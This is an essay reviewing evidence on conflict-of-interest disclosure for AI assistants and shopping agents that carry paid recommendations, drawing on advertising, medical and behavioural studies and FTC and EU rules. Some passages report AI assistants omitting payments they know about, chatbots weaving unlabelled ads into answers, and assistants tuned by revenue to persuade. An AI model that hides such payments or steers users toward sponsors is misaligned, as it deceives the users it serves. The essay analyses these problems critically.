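Erickson would have an assistant disclose a conflict whenever a reasonable person would think that its ownership, finances or politics had compromised it. A platform funded by payday lenders would mention this when someone asked about small-business loans, and Grok could remind people who ask about Elon Musk that he owns it. This test covers conflicts that don't come from paid advertising, but companies would have to decide which ones a reasonable person would find compromising.

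### Six steps from a payment to a better choice

A disclosure protects a user from a bad recommendation only if all of the following happen:

1. The platform makes the disclosure.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user understands it.
4. The user believes that the payment could have affected this advice.
5. The user acts on it, by discounting the advice enough or looking elsewhere.
6. A better option is available.

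A disclosure can do fairly well at every step and still protect few people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of paid recommendations carry a label, 50% of users notice it, 70% of those understand it, 60% of those believe it matters, 50% of those act on it, and 80% of those can find something better. Multiplying these figures shows that the disclosure would protect users in about 7.6% of cases.

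Conflicts of interest often go undisclosed. Cain cites a survey in which scientific articles disclosed fewer than 1% of their authors' conflicts. An AI assistant can also leave out a payment it has information about, as the models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment usually did.

### Labels on news articles

Native advertising is paid content that looks like the articles around it, which makes it a good comparison for a paid recommendation inside an AI's answer. In two experiments published as *Going Native* (2015), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested whether readers recognise native advertising. In the first, 242 people read a page with one ordinary news story and one advertisement written as a story. The researchers varied the position of the advertisement's label and its wording ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by").

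The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports that only 17 people, or 7%, recognised the native advertisement as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" than when it used "brand voice" or "presented by".

The second experiment tracked readers' eyes. 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the article, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Yet only 17% recognised that the article was an advertisement, so many evidently looked at the label without understanding it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) likewise cite several studies in which many people who noticed the word "sponsored" didn't know that it meant paid advertising.

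Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes a later experiment in which people recognised native advertising significantly more often when the label combined explicit wording with a prominent format. An assistant could put "Paid: this hotel gives us 10% of the price" beside the hotel's name. Erickson suggests putting the disclosure at the top of the message. That was the worst position in the eye-tracking experiment, although a short chat message may not work like a long article.

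### A "Sponsored" link in a chatbot

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. It inferred each user's interests from the chat, picked a product at random from ten that matched the topic, and had GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 mention it. The researchers told 179 Americans that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some participants saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw advertisements with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. The link opened a list of the advertised products and the reason for showing them.

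Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. About half of the people shown the label didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it (the paper gives both numbers). More people than that asked the chatbot why it was advertising or told it to stop, so an assistant should be able to answer such questions accurately and change the setting.

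People rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. When the researchers later raised the subject of advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative. A platform that chose between versions based on user ratings would therefore have a reason to drop the label.

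The experiment had only about 30 people for each combination of model and version, and they were allowed about 11 minutes with the chatbot. The chatbot also advertised in every answer where the product was even remotely relevant. Tang and colleagues point out that rarer advertisements might annoy people less but be harder to spot.

### Whether people believe a disclosure and act on it

Tang and colleagues' label lowered trust, but disclosures don't always. Cain describes research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may make the same exception for it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) examines short, clear disclosures in blogs, where they compete with other information. Readers may take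 such a disclosure as a sign that the blogger is an expert.

Disclosure can also make users distrust good advice. If an assistant recommends the best kettle and discloses a commission on it, a wary user may buy a worse one. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines how disclosure affects the relationship when the advice is good.

People who believe a disclosure still have to work out how far to discount the advice. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, others that it came from someone trying to push them down. Although the students could win $100 for accuracy, their answers followed the suggested numbers, and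 the warnings made no significant difference.

Training may not solve this. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which 838 reviewers at a medical journal assessed 1,480 manuscripts. Only one group received the authors' conflict declarations. The declarations changed neither the reviewers' recommendations nor their ratings of the research, according to Maderer's *Study* (2019), a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. The reviewers may have thought the declarations added little because they had the whole manuscript to judge, whereas someone choosing a loan through an assistant has much less information.

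In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) found that letters about doctors' ties to industry informed patients. They concluded, however, that disclosure was not a complete solution if the aim was for patients to allow for bias in their decisions.

People may follow advice even when they distrust it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found in four experiments that disclosure lowered trust but could make people worry that refusing the advice would look like an accusation. The advisers in these experiments were human. An assistant might create the same pressure if it expresses hurt feelings, but probably wouldn't if it lets users skip a suggestion without comment.

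### Advisers who exaggerated after a disclosure

Disclosure can also change the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which students guessed the value of jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, the 147 participants were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely and then suggest a value.

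Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, and always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers disclosed this to only some of the estimators, in large bold type under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
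|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice than when the conflict was hidden, which was too little to offset the exaggeration. Their errors grew and their pay fell, although the fall in pay narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

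Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Their later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), tests both.

In the coin experiment, people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and discounting it could make a guess worse. Cain therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had better information than estimators and wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when they hid it and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 with or without a disclosure, so writing a disclosure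 did not by itself inflate the advice.

In a direct replication published in 2019, Sah again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The replication alone found little or no effect on their clients, but the combined data from both studies showed that disclosure left clients financially worse off, so the evidence is firmer for advisers than for clients.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce advisers' bias when they thought the norm was to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust*, are sceptical of the encouraging laboratory results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

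Reputation is another possible safeguard. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Assistants also compete for users, but it is harder for a rival to attract users who would lose a year of history by switching.

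An assistant's maker can compensate for a label, even though software has no guilt for disclosure to relieve. Suppose a platform adds "Sponsored" to its recommendations, sees sales fall, and tests new versions of the assistant by revenue. It will keep the more persuasive version, even if nobody intends to offset the label. Salvi and colleagues gave their book-selling chatbot the same instructions with and without labels, so the small drop they measured doesn't account for this kind of response by the seller.

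### American and European disclosure duties

In the United States, the FTC requires clear and conspicuous disclosure of advertising. Its Endorsement Guides call for disclosure of any connection between a seller and an endorser that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of the endorsement. The guides explain how the FTC applies its general power against deceptive practices and are not a separate law.

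A paid mention of a kettle in an assistant's answer looks much like an endorsement, since users would probably take it as the assistant's own assessment. An undisclosed commission that raises the kettle's ranking is similar if users would trust the advice less once they knew about it. The guides fit poorly where a platform has selected its assistant by how much total advertising revenue it brings in, because no particular seller is connected to the answer.

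Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the guides should "theoretically" apply to agents, but that nobody yet knew whether or how regulators would enforce them. The FTC actions they list against AI companies all date from 2024 and concerned false marketing claims, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". They think the FTC's power against unfair practices might also cover agents that favour their makers' products. The FTC's website hosts slides from Tang and colleagues' *Ads That Talk Back*, the published version of the chatbot study, but the slides are not FTC guidance.

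Since May 2022, the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices has banned traders from showing consumers search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically to rank products higher. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. Under the preamble to the amendment that added the ban, a higher commission counts as payment if it buys a better position, but a general listing fee does not.

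If someone asks an assistant for hotels in Lisbon and gets a ranked list of three, the rule probably applies to a hotel that paid to be listed first. Whether it applies to a paragraph recommending a single hotel is less clear, because a court would have to treat that paragraph as a search result. The rule probably doesn't cover a flat commission from every hotel, even though the commission gives the platform a reason to encourage booking. It probably doesn't cover a tendency the model learned from past revenue either.

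Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring each advertisement to show that it is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and why the user is seeing it. But the article covers online platforms that publish material from their users, so it may not cover a private conversation with an assistant. Pouryousef and colleagues note that both American and European rules assume a person sees the advertisement next to its label.

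### The options the user never sees

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have other options if they dislike the terms. Agents make these conditions harder to meet. If an agent books a hotel and discloses that the hotel pays a commission, the user still doesn't know which hotels the agent rejected or why, and could find out only by repeating the search they delegated to save time.

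A platform could answer part of this objection by disclosing the best unpaid alternative. An agent might report that it has found flight B, which earns the platform $60 in commission, and that the best flight without a commission is A, at $350. The user could then choose A without searching again. But the platform picks the comparison, and could show an unpaid flight with two bad connections to make B look attractive. The agent would also still omit flight C, which it never saw because the airline wouldn't pay to be listed.

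Their criticism is therefore convincing when the platform discloses only that it earns a commission, but weaker when the disclosure also includes a fair alternative. In both cases the platform earns more when the user picks B, which is a reason to pair disclosure with a ban on harmful steering, as their proposal does.

### Disclosures that users don't have to read

A disclosure can help users who never read it if a regulator, auditor or competitor reads it. A regulator with a list of payments could check whether an assistant recommends the hotels that pay most, then demand the records needed to test whether its recommendations would differ without the payments. A competitor that takes no commissions could publish a price comparison. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books an expensive partner hotel.

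Evidence from medicine on how well disclosure works is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both generic and branded drugs, so the law may have made doctors cautious instead of removing a bias towards sponsors. The federal disclosure law of 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more.

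Publicity can change behaviour, but it doesn't reliably reduce conflicts of interest. Regulators and auditors need different information than users do. A user choosing a kettle needs one clear sentence, while an auditor needs the commission rates, the ranking formula, the list of excluded sellers and the records of experiments. Much of that could stay confidential, which would answer a platform's objection that publishing its formula would help sellers manipulate it.

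### When software does the buying

An agent that reorders printer ink at night may compare products, accept an offer and pay without anyone reading the page. A visible label then protects the user only if the agent takes it into account. Unlike the students in Cain's study, however, software can remove a known influence exactly.

In the earlier kettle example, kettle B beat kettle A by 8.8 to 8.6 because it paid a higher commission. If the shop disclosed both commissions and their weight in the ranking, the buyer's agent could subtract their effect, which is 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B. A would then lead by 8 to 7, and the agent could buy it.

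To make this possible, a machine-readable disclosure would need more than a "sponsored" flag. The fields that Pouryousef and colleagues propose, such as the advertiser and the link's real destination, are a start, but a buying agent would also need:

- the amount or rate of the payment, and who receives it;
- the product's position without the payment;
- whether sellers had to pay to be considered at all;
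- a dated, signed record that the seller or platform can't alter later.

Current practice falls well short of this. Pouryousef and colleagues checked advertisements from tools for five elements: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for selection, the commercial relationship and separation from unpaid results. The average advertisement had 0.8 of the five, and none had them all. Advertisements in structured data fields averaged 3.0, compared with 1.17 for those labelled in ordinary text. Part of that gap exists because a structured field, by design, labels the advertisement and separates it from unpaid results.

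Disclosure also helps only if whoever reads it acts for the user. If the shop's own agent does the buying, the shop is disclosing its commission to itself. Even an independent agent needs instructions, because experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite found that sponsored tags change which products agents choose. A user could set a rule in advance, such as buying a sponsored option only when no equivalent unsponsored one is cheaper, and asking in all other cases. The receipt could show the payment and the best unsponsored alternative, so the user could check a month's purchases in one sitting.

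Checking links for commission codes would expose some sellers who lie in these fields, since Pouryousef and colleagues found such codes in 41.7% of advertising links. Ad-blocking lists would help little, since the main one recognised only 4.5% of the links. A payment that leaves no trace in the link would be visible only in the companies' accounts, which a regulator would need the power to inspect.
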